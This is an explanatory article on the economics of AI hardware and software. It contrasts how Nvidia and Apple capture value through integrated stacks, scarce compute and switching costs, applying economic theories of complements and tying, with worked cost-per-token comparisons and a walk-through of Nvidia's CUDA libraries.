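# Nvidia, Apple and who profits from AI: integrated hardware and software, scarce compute and market concentration

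## Nvidia, Apple and the chain of suppliers behind an AI feature

The American companies Nvidia and Apple earn money from artificial intelligence in different ways. Nvidia designs the chips that do most of the world's AI computing, and sells them to businesses as complete systems, with the software and networking that run them. Apple sells phones, computers and watches to consumers, and designs their main chips, operating systems and AI features together. Each company therefore has an integrated stack, meaning chips, system software and services that one firm designs and sells together. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Apple (2026) reported revenue of $479 billion for the fiscal year that ended on 26 September 2026.

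Neither Nvidia nor Apple owns a factory that makes advanced chips, and neither could deliver an AI feature alone. Both belong to the AI supply chain, the line of firms that runs from the makers of chip-making equipment to the seller of the finished feature, each selling to the next. Each stage is called a layer. A firm's value capture is the part of a product's revenue that it keeps as profit. Economists, investors and competition authorities disagree about what determines value capture in AI, particularly how much of it comes from owning an integrated stack.

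### One request, from the phone to the data centre and back

Suppose an iPhone owner holds down the side button and asks the phone to find a hotel booking in an old email and plan a day around the hotel's address. Siri AI, the assistant Apple released on 14 September 2026, responds using models based on Google's Gemini technology.

The first steps happen on the phone. Apple (2026) said in its June announcement that Siri AI uses a "system orchestrator" to reach the Spotlight index, a searchable catalogue of the owner's messages, emails and photos that stays on the device. A model on the phone then checks whether the phone can finish the task. Apple described this check in privacy notes that predate Siri AI, but the new assistant keeps the same division between phone and server. The phone may be able to find the email without using a server. Apple has two language models for its devices, one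 with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion for its most capable hardware. The larger model does not fit in a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps it in flash storage and loads between 1 and 4 billion parameters for a given request.

Planning the day probably takes a bigger model. In that case the phone sends only the relevant data to Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers that Apple designed to process requests without storing them. Apple's own servers, which use Apple chips, run a general-purpose model. The hardest requests, which need long reasoning or software tools, go to a model named AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Those servers also contain Intel processors and a Google security chip, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, and Nvidia identifies its own part as the Blackwell generation. Apple still controls the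 software, because its devices trust a server only if Apple has cryptographically approved what the server runs. The server then sends the answer back to the phone and, by Apple's account, retains nothing.

An iPhone owner sees one assistant and has paid one company for the phone, but answering a request can involve several others. Google buys accelerators from Nvidia, which pays a Taiwanese firm to make them, and that firm buys machines from a Dutch one. Apple decides which requests go to Google, and those handled on the phone or on Apple's own servers use no Nvidia chips.

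### What the chips do, and why they need software

A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. To write one token (a word or a piece of a word), a chip multiplies the parameters by numbers that represent the text so far and adds up the results. This takes roughly two operations per parameter, so Apple's 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 billion operations per token. An ordinary processor, or CPU, is good at carrying out long, varied sequences of instructions, a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. Engineers developed GPUs to draw video games, where every pixel needs much the same calculation, and AI turned out to need the same kind of arithmetic. Chips suited to this work are called accelerators. GPUs are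 the most common kind, and another is the tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google designed specifically for AI.

An AI chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text, and its arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. AI accelerators in data centres therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. A shortage of HBM limits the number of accelerators that can be made, however many processors the factories produce.

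The iPhone owner's request is an example of inference, in which a finished model applies what it has learned to a new input. During training, which comes earlier, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and images, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this on thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Apple did the main part of this training on TPUs it used through the cloud, so the chips that trained the assistant's models and the chips that answer the request have different designers.

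The difference between training and inference affects who gets paid. A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, while the cost of inference grows with every request. Training also needs thousands of accelerators that exchange data continuously, which favours a supplier of whole systems. Inference buyers care more about speed and the cost of each answer, and some commentators expect custom chips to win more of that market. *BaseRT* (2026), a technical paper on running models on Apple's computers, cites a projection that inference will use more computing power than training for the first time in 2027.

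An accelerator is useless without software. A chip carries out only its own numerical instructions, which almost nobody writes by hand, so it needs a *compiler* to translate a programmer's code into them. It also needs a *driver*, which lets the operating system pass work to the chip. *Libraries* are collections of ready-made routines, for example for multiplying large tables of numbers, that specialists have tuned to one chip's memory and arithmetic units. With a poor library, the chip may run at a fraction of its speed. Researchers usually work in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the libraries for them. When Apple added units for AI arithmetic to the GPU of its M5 chip, programs could not use them until someone had written low-level code for the new interface. *BaseRT* describes that work. Nvidia's equivalent software is CUDA, a programming platform that runs only on Nvidia chips.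 Models also need fitting to chips. Apple optimised AFM 3 Cloud Pro for Nvidia's GPUs and the rest of the family for its own silicon.

### The layers and their main firms

The cloud and the phone are the visible end of the chain. Most of its layers lie further back.

| Layer | What it supplies | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Machines that print circuits on silicon | ASML |
| Chip-design software | Tools to draw and test a chip before manufacture | Synopsys, Cadence |
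| Foundry | Manufacture of chips that other firms design | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| Memory | HBM and ordinary memory chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Accelerator design | GPUs, TPUs and similar chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon |
| Servers and networking | Machines, and the links that join thousands of accelerators | Nvidia, Broadcom, Dell, Cisco |
| Cloud | Computing power for rent | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave |
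| Model | Trained AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| Device and operating system | The product in the user's hand | Apple, Google, Samsung, Microsoft |

Some of these layers depend largely or entirely on one firm. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the latest generations of chips, and its rivals Nikon and Canon never brought one to market. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the dominant foundry, and Nvidia and Apple compete for its capacity. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites a 2024 statement by TSMC's leadership that 99 percent of the world's AI accelerators use its technologies. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and HBM into a working accelerator.

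Economists call a supplier *upstream* of its customer and the customer *downstream* of its supplier. In AI, these positions are less clear-cut than a table suggests. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, producing a network of about 9,700 organisations. It ranked the better-connected ones by how far upstream they sit. Among suppliers of goods and services, TSMC ranked furthest upstream. In the trade in models alone, only the US military ranked further downstream than Apple, which fits Apple's reliance on Google for the technology behind its assistant. The ranking counts reported relationships regardless of their dollar value. The search began from 36 model developers, so it covers memory makers and equipment firms less fully than AI laboratories.

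Money can also flow from Nvidia back to its customers. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI computing, buys Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and agreed to buy, up to 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell. In a case like this, Nvidia's revenue depends partly on money it has invested or promised.

The OECD distinguishes *fabless* firms, which design chips for sale and pay a foundry to make them, from *systems companies*, which also use a foundry but design chips for their own products. Nvidia is fabless, though it now often sells whole racks. Its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs with Nvidia's own processors and networking. Apple is a systems company. It sells no chips to other manufacturers, so its chip design earns money only if someone buys a device that contains the chips.

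Nvidia sells to a small number of very large buyers, including the hyperscalers (the few largest cloud companies). These buyers can negotiate, and several design their own accelerators. Apple, by contrast, sells to hundreds of millions of people, none of whom can bargain over the price of a phone.

Many of the largest AI firms work across several layers of the supply chain, while others concentrate on one. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides the chain into five broad layers and examines the 20 largest AI firms. Nvidia and Apple are active in most or all of the five, counting what they build for their own use. TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix are also among the 20, though each stays close to a single layer. A firm can evidently become very valuable either by combining layers or by controlling one that others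 cannot bypass.

### Gross margin, rent and concentration

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a firm sold. Nvidia's was 74.8 percent in the October quarter, so about $75 of every $100 that customers paid was left for research, other expenses, taxes and profit. Apple's was 47.9 percent in the quarter to 26 September, including about one percentage point from tariff refunds. The two companies had almost the same sales in these quarters ($115.8 billion at Nvidia and $114.5 billion at Apple), so Nvidia had roughly $87 billion left after direct costs and Apple had roughly $55 billion.

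These figures are only a first indication of how much value each company captures from AI. Nearly all of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres, and most of it is due to AI. Apple's margin is an average over phones, computers, subscriptions and App Store commissions, so it doesn't show what Siri AI contributes. Gross margin is also calculated before research and sales costs, although at Nvidia these were only $9.2 billion, leaving an operating income of $77.5 billion.

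Economic rent is the profit a supplier earns beyond what it needs to stay in business, pay for research and give investors a normal return. If a hypothetical accelerator sells for $30,000 and its maker needs only $18,000 to keep designing and selling such chips, the rent is $12,000. The maker's accounts would look the same whether buyers paid the extra $12,000 because the chip was scarce that year or because their software ran on no other chip. New factories would remove the rent if it came from scarcity, but might barely reduce it if it came from software. Most of the dispute over Nvidia's margin is about which of these cases it resembles.

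Concentration is how far a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent has a concentration index of 80² + 10² + 10² = 6,600. A monopoly has the maximum index of 10,000, and four equal firms have an index of 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same figure, which is about 1.5 in the first example. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index layer by layer and found it far higher in chip production than in clouds or models.

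The result depends heavily on how one defines the market. Suppose that the three firms in the example sell 80, 10 and 10 chips, and that a cloud company makes another 60 for its own use. Counting those 60 lowers the largest share from 80 to 50 percent and the index from 6,600 to about 3,980, although sales are unchanged. Even if the market is well defined, a high index is weak evidence about profit. Akimitsu, citing the economist Carl Shapiro, notes that a market can become concentrated because an efficient firm wins customers as well as because competition has weakened. Why the firm's share is high and what would happen if it raised its price matter more than the index itself.

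### Rival explanations of who profits

Some argue that Nvidia profits from integration because its chips, software and networking work better together than parts from several suppliers would, so customers pay more for the whole system and would lose money and time by leaving. Others think control of the device matters most, and that Apple can earn money from AI whichever company's model answers a request because it controls the phone and the operating system. Those who emphasise shortages argue that accelerators, HBM and advanced packaging have been scarce, so their suppliers can charge high prices until new factories open. Sceptics think Nvidia's margin reflects a temporary lead that will shrink as AMD, Google and other chip designers improve their hardware and software. Some also expect the gains to shift towards cloud providers, AI developers and users as large buyers bargain harder and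 competition turns cheaper computing into better products and lower prices.

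## Why joining hardware and software can raise profit

Economists worked out most of the theory behind these explanations long before AI accelerators, using medical scanners, punch cards and games consoles as examples. Several of the arguments make different assumptions about competition, which is why they seem to contradict one another.

### Complementary assets and added value

A company can invent something valuable and earn little from it. EMI, a British company that also made records, developed the CAT scanner, and its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979. EMI brought the scanner to the American market in 1973, but it had lost the market lead by 1978 and left the business by the eighth year. The economist David Teece explains this failure in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a paper he published in 1986. The scanner was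 more sophisticated than hospitals' usual equipment, so they wanted training and servicing, which EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare could provide both, and they were able to copy the scanner's essential features once it was on sale.

Training and servicing were complements to the scanner, meaning that they made it more valuable. Teece argues that who profits from an invention depends on how specialised such assets are and how easy the invention is to copy. Running shoes can be made mostly with general-purpose equipment that many factories have, so a factory owner has little power over the designer. Mazda's rotary engine and its specialised repair shops depended on each other, and Teece calls such assets *cospecialised*. If rivals can easily copy an invention and one firm controls a specialised asset that all of them need, that firm could conceivably take the entire profit.

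Nvidia owns both CUDA and the chips it is cospecialised with, but not the factories that make the chips. Nvidia and Apple have kept large margins while leaving manufacturing to other companies, which Teece doubted American firms could do for long. He expected most of the profit to go to low-cost manufacturers in places such as Japan, Korea and Taiwan. His theory can explain the two companies' margins if their designs and software are hard to copy, but not on the grounds that advanced chip-making is a generic service, because TSMC has so few rivals.

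Brandenburger and Stuart (1996) argue in *Value-Based Business Strategy* that, under certain conditions, a firm cannot capture more than its added value. A firm's added value is the value that everyone in a market creates together, minus what they would create without that firm.

The hypothetical accelerator from earlier sells for $30,000 and costs its maker $18,000 to supply. Suppose a buyer values it at $50,000 and values a rival's chip, which costs the same to supply, at $38,000. Selling the accelerator creates $32,000 of value, while selling the rival's chip would create $20,000. The $12,000 difference is the first maker's added value and the most it can keep, so it can charge at most $30,000. At any higher price, the rival could offer the buyer a better deal and still cover its costs. If the rival has sold out, the first maker's added value rises to the full $32,000 and its highest possible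 price to $50,000, even though neither chip has changed.

Integration can raise a firm's added value by making its product better or cheaper to supply. It can also do so by making a rival's product less useful, which is why competition authorities take an interest. Added value limits how much profit a firm can capture, but when several firms are indispensable, that limit does little to determine how they divide the profit. If a chip design and the only factory able to make it are worth $100 together and nothing apart, each owner has an added value of $100, and they have to bargain over the split. Nvidia and TSMC are in a roughly similar position.

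### The price of two complements

Two monopolists that sell complementary products separately will together charge more and earn less than one monopolist selling both. This is the oldest argument for joining complements. *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) traces it to Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician who published it in 1838.

Suppose one firm sells a chip at price p and another sells the only software for it at price q. Neither product is any use alone, and supplying one more unit costs nothing. Buyers take

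Q = 100 − (p + q)

units of the pair. The chip maker's profit is p × (100 − p − q). If it treats the software price as given, its best price is p = (100 − q)/2. By the same reasoning, the software firm chooses q = (100 − p)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm charges 33.3. A single owner would instead choose the total price P that makes P × (100 − P) as large as possible, which is 50.

| Sellers | Total price | Units sold | Joint profit | Buyers' surplus |
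|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Two separate firms | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 556 |
| Three separate firms | 75 | 25 | 1,875 | 313 |

Buyers' surplus is what the product is worth to buyers minus what they pay. It more than doubles when one firm sells both the chip and the software instead of two firms selling them separately, and profit rises too. This happens because a price cut by the chip maker also brings the software firm more customers. A chip maker that doesn't own the software ignores that benefit, so it cuts its price too little. Nvidia provides CUDA without a separate charge and makes its money on hardware, much as the single owner in the example could charge 50 for the chip and nothing for the software.

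The gain depends on the seller of each product having market power. If many firms competed to supply the software, its price would fall to its cost of zero, and the chip maker could charge 50 and earn the whole 2,500 without owning software. Separate firms can also avoid the double markup by contract, for example by agreeing on a fixed fee instead of a charge per unit.

Two firms can lose profit by merging when a third stays separate. With three separate firms, each earns 625, so any two together earn 1,250. If two merge, the market goes back to two sellers, each earning 1,111. The merged pair earns 139 less than before, while the third firm earns 486 more. The merger lowers the total price and raises the combined profit of all three, but the third firm takes more than the whole increase by raising its own price. This is an extreme case, because all the sellers set prices freely and simultaneously,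 whereas chip designers and foundries sign long contracts. Still, it is a reason to doubt that an integrated firm keeps all the gains from integrating when it depends on a powerful supplier.

Integration has benefits beyond price. Farrell and Weiser also describe the *hold-up* problem, in which a firm invests in something that works only with its partner's product and the partner then demands better terms. Common ownership removes that danger and allows faster changes to the interface between products, such as the software interface to the new arithmetic units in Apple's M5 chip. Sega developed the operating system, equipment and leading games for its Genesis console in-house to control what it offered. The drawback of this approach is that outsiders may have better ideas. The handheld-computer maker Palm decided to separate its software from its hardware, probably in part to reassure other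 manufacturers that it would treat them fairly.

### Why a monopolist may want cheap complements

Economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that a firm with a monopoly usually cannot collect a second monopoly profit by taking over the products used with its own. *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) quotes an example from the legal scholar Richard Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a unit of data processing, which takes one second of computer time and ten punch cards. Competing suppliers sell cards at their cost of 1 cent each, so the owner of the only computer can charge 90 cents for the computer time. If the owner makes customers buy its own cards at 10 cents each, the cards alone come to $1 and the computer time has to be free. After paying 10 cents to make the cards, the owner still has 90 cents.

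Farrell and Weiser extend the argument to the quality of the complement. Suppose competing studios supply games that give each owner of a console $100 of benefit, while a monopoly in games would give only $70. The console maker could take over the games market and earn $20 per owner there, but buyers would then pay $30 less for the console, leaving the company $10 worse off per owner. If it could instead add games of its own that raised the benefit to $105, while breaking even on them, it could charge $5 more for the console. A platform owner therefore has a reason to enter the market for a complement when it can improve the complement, and to stay out when it would make the complement worse.

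A firm can raise its profit by making the complements to its product cheaper. In the pricing example, the chip maker earns 1,111 when a monopolist sells the software and 2,500 when competition or a free alternative drives the software price to zero. A firm can lower a complement's price by publishing technical information, helping new suppliers enter the market or giving the complement away. Teece reports that IBM, for example, published technical information about the operating system of its 1981 personal computer, and that by mid-1983 IBM and outside firms had produced at least 3,000 hardware and software products for the machine.

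Every firm in the AI supply chain can try to lower the price of the products that complement its own. Nvidia benefits from cheap models and plentiful cloud capacity because they increase demand for accelerators. AI developers and cloud companies benefit from cheap accelerators, and Apple benefits from cheap models. A hyperscaler that designs its own chip may be trying to lower the price of a complement as much as to enter the chip business.

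### When closing off a complement pays

The Chicago argument depends on the market for the complement staying competitive whatever the monopolist does. Whinston instead considered a market with few sellers, each with fixed costs to cover, and asked whether a monopolist could drive a rival out by *tying*, selling one product only together with another.

Whinston began with two products that customers use independently. Suppose a firm makes $10,000 on each unit of a product that only it sells, and $500 on each unit of another that a rival also sells. If the firm sells them separately, losing a customer for the contested product costs it $500. If it designs them to work only as a set, losing that customer costs it $10,500, so it will cut the price of the set much further to keep the customer. The rival then sells less, and may leave the market if its sales no longer cover its fixed costs. In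 Whinston's basic model, tying can drive out the rival only if the firm cannot easily undo the tie, for example because the tie is built into the product's design. Otherwise the firm would do just as well by selling the products separately.

For complements used in fixed proportions, he found that the Chicago conclusion mostly holds. If customers can't use the contested component without the monopolised one, a better rival version of the contested component helps the monopolist, which can sell more of the monopolised component and charge more for it. The conclusion can fail if customers have an inferior alternative to the monopolised component, because that limits how much of the benefit the monopolist can capture through its price. It can also fail if the contested component has another use, such as replacement parts, from which the monopolist earns nothing.

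Buyers can get accelerators from AMD or rent Google's TPUs, so Nvidia's chips are not essential to AI in the strict sense that the Chicago argument requires. Some networking equipment can also connect other designers' accelerators. Nvidia might therefore gain by weakening independent networking suppliers, although in Whinston's model it could also lose. He found no general answer to whether tying harms buyers.

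In *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, Carlton and Waldman showed that a monopolist can use tying to keep its position in later periods or to extend it into a newly emerging market. Their analysis depends on entry costs and on *network externalities*, which arise when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. A firm that sells a successful complement today has customers and income that could help it launch a rival to the main product later, and tying can deny it both. In a later exchange with the economist Jean Tirole, Carlton and Waldman agreed that the main danger from tying comes when it makes rivals leave or raises their costs, but they thought this could happen in a wider set of circumstances than he did.

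Farrell and Weiser use the Netscape web browser to show how a complement can threaten a monopolist. In the short run, the browser made a personal computer running Microsoft's Windows more useful. In the long run, programs written for the browser could have run on any operating system, which would have made Windows less important. Microsoft saw the threat and set out to undermine the browser. AI has close parallels. A software framework that worked equally well on every accelerator would be useful to Nvidia's customers but dangerous to Nvidia. Another company's assistant that handled most of what people do on a phone would make the iPhone better at first, but might later make it easy to replace.

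Farrell and Weiser list eight exceptions. One is *price discrimination*, or charging some customers more than others for much the same thing. A company that controls the complement can charge heavily for extras that its keenest customers need, and may block independent suppliers to protect that income. Another exception comes from regulation. Suppose a firm earns $10 per customer by keeping its platform closed, and thinks that opening it would earn either $6 or $12 instead, with equal probability. If it could close the platform again after earning only $6, it would expect an average of about $11 from opening it. If regulators would forbid it to close again, the average falls to $9, which is less than the $10 it already earns, so it keeps the platform closed.

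Firms also make mistakes. Farrell and Weiser cite the argument that Apple should have licensed its operating system to other computer makers in the early 1980s, as Microsoft did, but failed to see how much competition among hardware makers would have helped it. That argument looked stronger in 2003 than it does now, because Apple has since built a far larger business on phones, whose operating system it also does not license. The closed approach may have suited early computers poorly, or Apple may have carried it out badly.

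### Switching costs and the size of the buyer

A switching cost is the money, time and risk involved in moving to a rival product. In a 2007 survey of the research, Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer describe how these costs let a seller charge existing customers more than it could charge new ones. For accelerators, a large part of the switching cost is *porting*, which means rewriting and testing software so that it runs well on a different chip.

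Suppose a buyer needs N chips and would have to spend S on porting. Let a be the performance advantage of its present supplier, measured in dollars per chip and including savings on electricity. The buyer stays as long as the extra price of N chips is no more than the extra performance plus the porting bill. Dividing by N gives the highest premium over the rival's price that the supplier can charge:

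premium per chip ≤ a + S/N

The second term depends heavily on the size of the buyer. Suppose the two chips perform equally well, so that a is zero. A company that buys 500,000 chips and faces a porting cost of $200 million will pay a premium of at most $400 a chip. One that buys 1,000 chips and faces a porting cost of $5 million will pay up to $5,000 a chip. The large company's software costs forty times as much to move, but the company spreads that cost over five hundred times as many chips. If the rival chip costs $30,000, the premiums are about 1 percent and 17 percent of its price.

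Lock-in alone is unlikely to explain Nvidia's whole margin. For porting costs alone to support a premium of $10,000 per chip for a buyer of 500,000 chips, moving that buyer's software to a rival's chips would have to cost $5 billion. Nvidia sells mainly to very large buyers, so a high premium on most of its sales must have another source, such as better performance or a rival's inability to deliver enough chips.

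The formula leaves out some things that could change the answer. Porting takes time, and a developer racing to release a model may lose more from a delay of several months than from the engineers' salaries. S should include that loss, which could be very large. But a small company that expects to buy 1,000 chips a year for five years, and can reuse its ported code throughout, should divide S by 5,000, which reduces its premium from $5,000 to $1,000. It can also leave the porting to a cloud company and rent the result. Sellers know that a new customer will be costly for rivals to win away, so they may compete for it with low prices, free software or engineering help. These can use up much of the profit that the switching cost later brings.

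For Apple, N is close to one. A person who would lose $300 in purchased apps, accessories and time by leaving the iPhone can spread that loss over only one phone, or a family's few devices. The sum may be small, but all of it can support a higher price for that phone.

### Profit and the layer that is not good enough

In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor argued that integrated firms do best while a product is not yet good enough for its customers. At that stage, engineers need to design the parts together to get as much performance as possible, and buyers will pay for any improvement. In their theory, integration stops paying once the product is good enough, because buyers then care more about price, convenience and choice. Standard interfaces let specialists supply the parts, and assemblers who all buy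 the same parts have little to compete on except price. The attractive profits move to whichever layer still limits what the product can do.

The personal computer is the usual example. IBM built its machine largely from standard parts, with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Other manufacturers were soon selling compatible machines. Teece, writing at the time, credited IBM's success to its complementary assets, above all its name, and thought the company might have "irreversibly eclipsed Apple". Most of the industry's profit later went to Intel and Microsoft, whose products the compatible machines also needed. Teece's theory can explain this, since the processor and the operating system were bottlenecks, but he had misjudged which asset was important, which is easy to do early in an industry's life.

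Christensen's theory has a similar weakness. It is hard to judge in advance when a product is good enough, so people can look at where profit went and claim afterwards that performance was lacking there. A fair test needs independent evidence of whether performance is good enough, such as whether buyers still pay extra for a faster chip or a more capable model. Supplying the component that limits performance is also not enough to earn a profit, because if ten firms can supply it, none of them has much added value.

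### What the theories predict for Nvidia and Apple

These theories lead to different expectations about the two companies, and later evidence can count for or against them.

| Theory | Nvidia | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary assets | It profits while its designs and CUDA are hard to copy. TSMC is able to demand a larger share. | It profits if several firms can supply a suitable model. A sole supplier could take much of the gain. |
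| Joint pricing of complements | It charges little for software and earns its profit on hardware. | It includes AI in the price of the device and prefers to pay model suppliers a fixed fee. |
| Single monopoly profit | It helps others to supply cheap models and cloud capacity. | It welcomes outside assistants, because better ones sell more iPhones. |
| Exclusion through tying | It ties most tightly the products that could also help rival chips. | It restricts assistants that could make the choice of phone unimportant. |
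| Switching costs | Small buyers pay the largest premiums, and the largest buyers move first. | Owners stay even when a rival phone is somewhat better value. |
| Profit at the weakest layer | Its margin falls once buyers stop paying for extra speed. | It gains once models are good enough to be interchangeable. |

Nvidia's high margin today is consistent with almost every explanation in its column, so changes in the margin are more informative than its level. If the margin comes from scarcity, new factories should reduce it much more than if it comes from software. If switching costs are the main cause, the margin should fall first on sales to companies large enough to pay for porting their software to other chips. If Nvidia's chips have a performance advantage, buyers who have already ported their software should still pay more for them.

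For Apple, the theories disagree most about openness. If Apple sees AI models only as complements, it would let iPhone owners use any assistant, with the same access to the phone's functions that Siri AI has. If it sees them as future rivals, it would keep the most useful functions for its own assistant. The price Google can ask for its model depends on how easily Apple could replace it. If losing Google's technology would leave Siri AI much worse for a year, Google has considerable added value and can ask for a high price. If Apple could switch to another developer's model in a few weeks, Google's added value is small, however good its model is.

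## The case that Nvidia's integrated system earns its profit

People who defend Nvidia's prices say its systems produce enough output to justify them. Companies that serve AI models to the public sell tokens, so Nvidia argues in *What is the real cost of running AI at scale* (2026) that buyers should compare the cost of a million tokens, not the hourly cost of a GPU. If a system costs twice as much to own and run but generates three times as many tokens, each token costs a third less.

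On this view, Nvidia designs its chips, software and networking to suit one another, which produces a saving that customers could not get elsewhere, and Nvidia's margin is its share of that saving. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that twofold gains from fitting the model, the low-level code and the chip to one another can multiply into a hundredfold gain. That would take six or seven doublings that did not interfere with one another, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

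### Why a dearer chip can be the cheaper choice

Suppose a rival's accelerator sells for $30,000 and lasts five years. Suppose also that connecting it to other chips costs $5,000, and that its share of the building and cooling equipment costs $8,000. If the chip and its cooling draw 2 kilowatts continuously and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds about $7,000 over the five years. The chip then makes up only 60 percent of the roughly $50,000 its owner spends.

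Now suppose Nvidia's chip does twice as much work as the rival's, so it replaces two of the rival's chips, which would cost $100,000 in total with everything around them. The most a buyer would pay for Nvidia's chip depends on the cost of everything else it needs.

| Cost over five years | Two rival chips | One Nvidia chip, drawing 2 kW | One Nvidia chip, drawing 4 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networking | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
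| Building and cooling | $16,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Electricity | $14,000 | $7,000 | $14,000 |
| Chips | $60,000 | up to $80,000 | up to $65,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

If Nvidia's chip draws no more power than the rival's, it is worth up to $80,000, which is 2.7 times the rival's price for twice the output. If it needs twice the power, most of the extra premium disappears. In general, the highest price is

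r × (p + c) − k

where r is the output of Nvidia's chip relative to the rival's, p is the rival's price, c is the rival chip's other costs and k is the other costs of Nvidia's chip.

The formula shows why software matters so much to this argument. In the 2-kilowatt case, each extra 10 percent of output adds $5,000 to the chip's value. If poor software limited the same chip to 1.4 times the rival's output, the chip would be worth $50,000 instead of $80,000.

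Because one Nvidia chip replaces two of the rival's, every $1,000 the rival cuts from its price lowers the most Nvidia can charge by $2,000. If the rival sold its chip for $18,000 instead of $30,000, Nvidia's highest price would fall from $80,000 to $56,000. A faster chip can support a very high price while its rivals also charge a lot, but it is badly exposed if they start a price war.

The same logic applies to real systems. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compares Nvidia's newest rack with the two versions of its Blackwell predecessor, GB200 and GB300. It estimates that owning and running one GPU costs a total of $3.57 an hour for Rubin, $2.36 for GB300 and $1.84 for GB200. A Rubin GPU therefore has to generate 1.94 times as many tokens per hour as a GB200 GPU to match its cost per token.

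Rubin's advantage over GB200 depends on how quickly each user's answer has to appear. A GPU that serves many users at once can read the model's parameters from memory once for all of them. Faster answers require serving fewer users at once, so the GPU has to read more for each token. At speeds of up to 100 tokens a second per user, each token costs about two-thirds as much on Rubin as on GB200, which implies that a Rubin GPU generates about 2.9 times as many tokens as a GB200 GPU. At 200 to 250 tokens a second, a token on Rubin costs about a third as much. At 350 tokens a second, neither Blackwell rack can serve the model at all.

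The Rubin speeds come from CoreWeave, a cloud company Nvidia has invested in, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified them. CoreWeave tested a pre-production rack on DeepSeek R1, which few people still use, though Ibarra and colleagues think a larger, newer model would have suited Rubin better. They also object to Nvidia's headline figure, a tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt, because it compares Rubin with GB200 running 2025 software. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* reports that the company promises an even larger gain for AI agents, a cost per token up to 35 times lower than GB300's. The largest cost advantage over GB300 in the SemiAnalysis comparison is about fivefold, at a speed where GB300 barely works. Agents are a different workload, but a buyer would still be unwise to plan on a 35-fold reduction in cost.

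At 200 tokens a second, Rubin's cost advantage over GB200 is about fivefold against the outdated 2025 baseline and threefold against the July 2026 one. Software improvements had apparently cut GB200's cost per token by about 40 percent in the meantime, on hardware that customers already owned. The figure is rough because different firms measured the two baselines.

Comparisons between Nvidia's own generations explain why customers upgrade, but not why they choose Nvidia over its competitors. InferenceX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that Nvidia cites, is better evidence for the company's case. In April 2026, GB300 had the lowest cost per token of the major platforms in the benchmark, at $0.123 per million tokens. However, that result covers only one speed, and Nvidia's most serious competition was still missing in late July, because Google had not submitted results for its seventh-generation TPU,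 nor had AMD for its MI455X rack.

### From a line of PyTorch to a kernel

A developer who wants to multiply two tables of numbers on a GPU writes one short line in PyTorch. A *kernel* does the actual work. This is a small program that thousands of the GPU's arithmetic units execute at once, each on its own piece of the data. Getting from the line to the kernel takes several steps:

1. PyTorch checks where the tables are and what number format they use. If they are in an Nvidia GPU's memory, it selects the Nvidia version of the operation.
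2. That version calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for multiplying tables. The library holds many kernels for the same job and picks one to suit the size of the tables, the number format and the generation of the GPU.
3. Nvidia's driver places the kernel in a queue, and the CPU moves on to the next line while the GPU works.
4. The GPU divides the result into tiles and gives each tile to one of its processing blocks. The block copies the numbers it needs from HBM into a small, fast memory of its own, multiplies them in circuits built for the purpose, and writes the finished tile back.

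The developer sees none of this, and similar code would run on an AMD chip using AMD's libraries. The developer's tie to Nvidia begins in step 2, because the operation's speed depends on whether someone has already written an excellent kernel for that exact case.

Other libraries do comparable work. cuDNN supplies operations specific to neural networks, such as *attention*, in which a model calculates how much each earlier word matters for predicting the next one. NCCL moves data between GPUs. In training, each GPU processes a different part of the text and calculates its own adjustments to the parameters. NCCL combines these adjustments so that every copy of the model stays identical. To find the fastest route for the data, it needs information about how the chips are connected.

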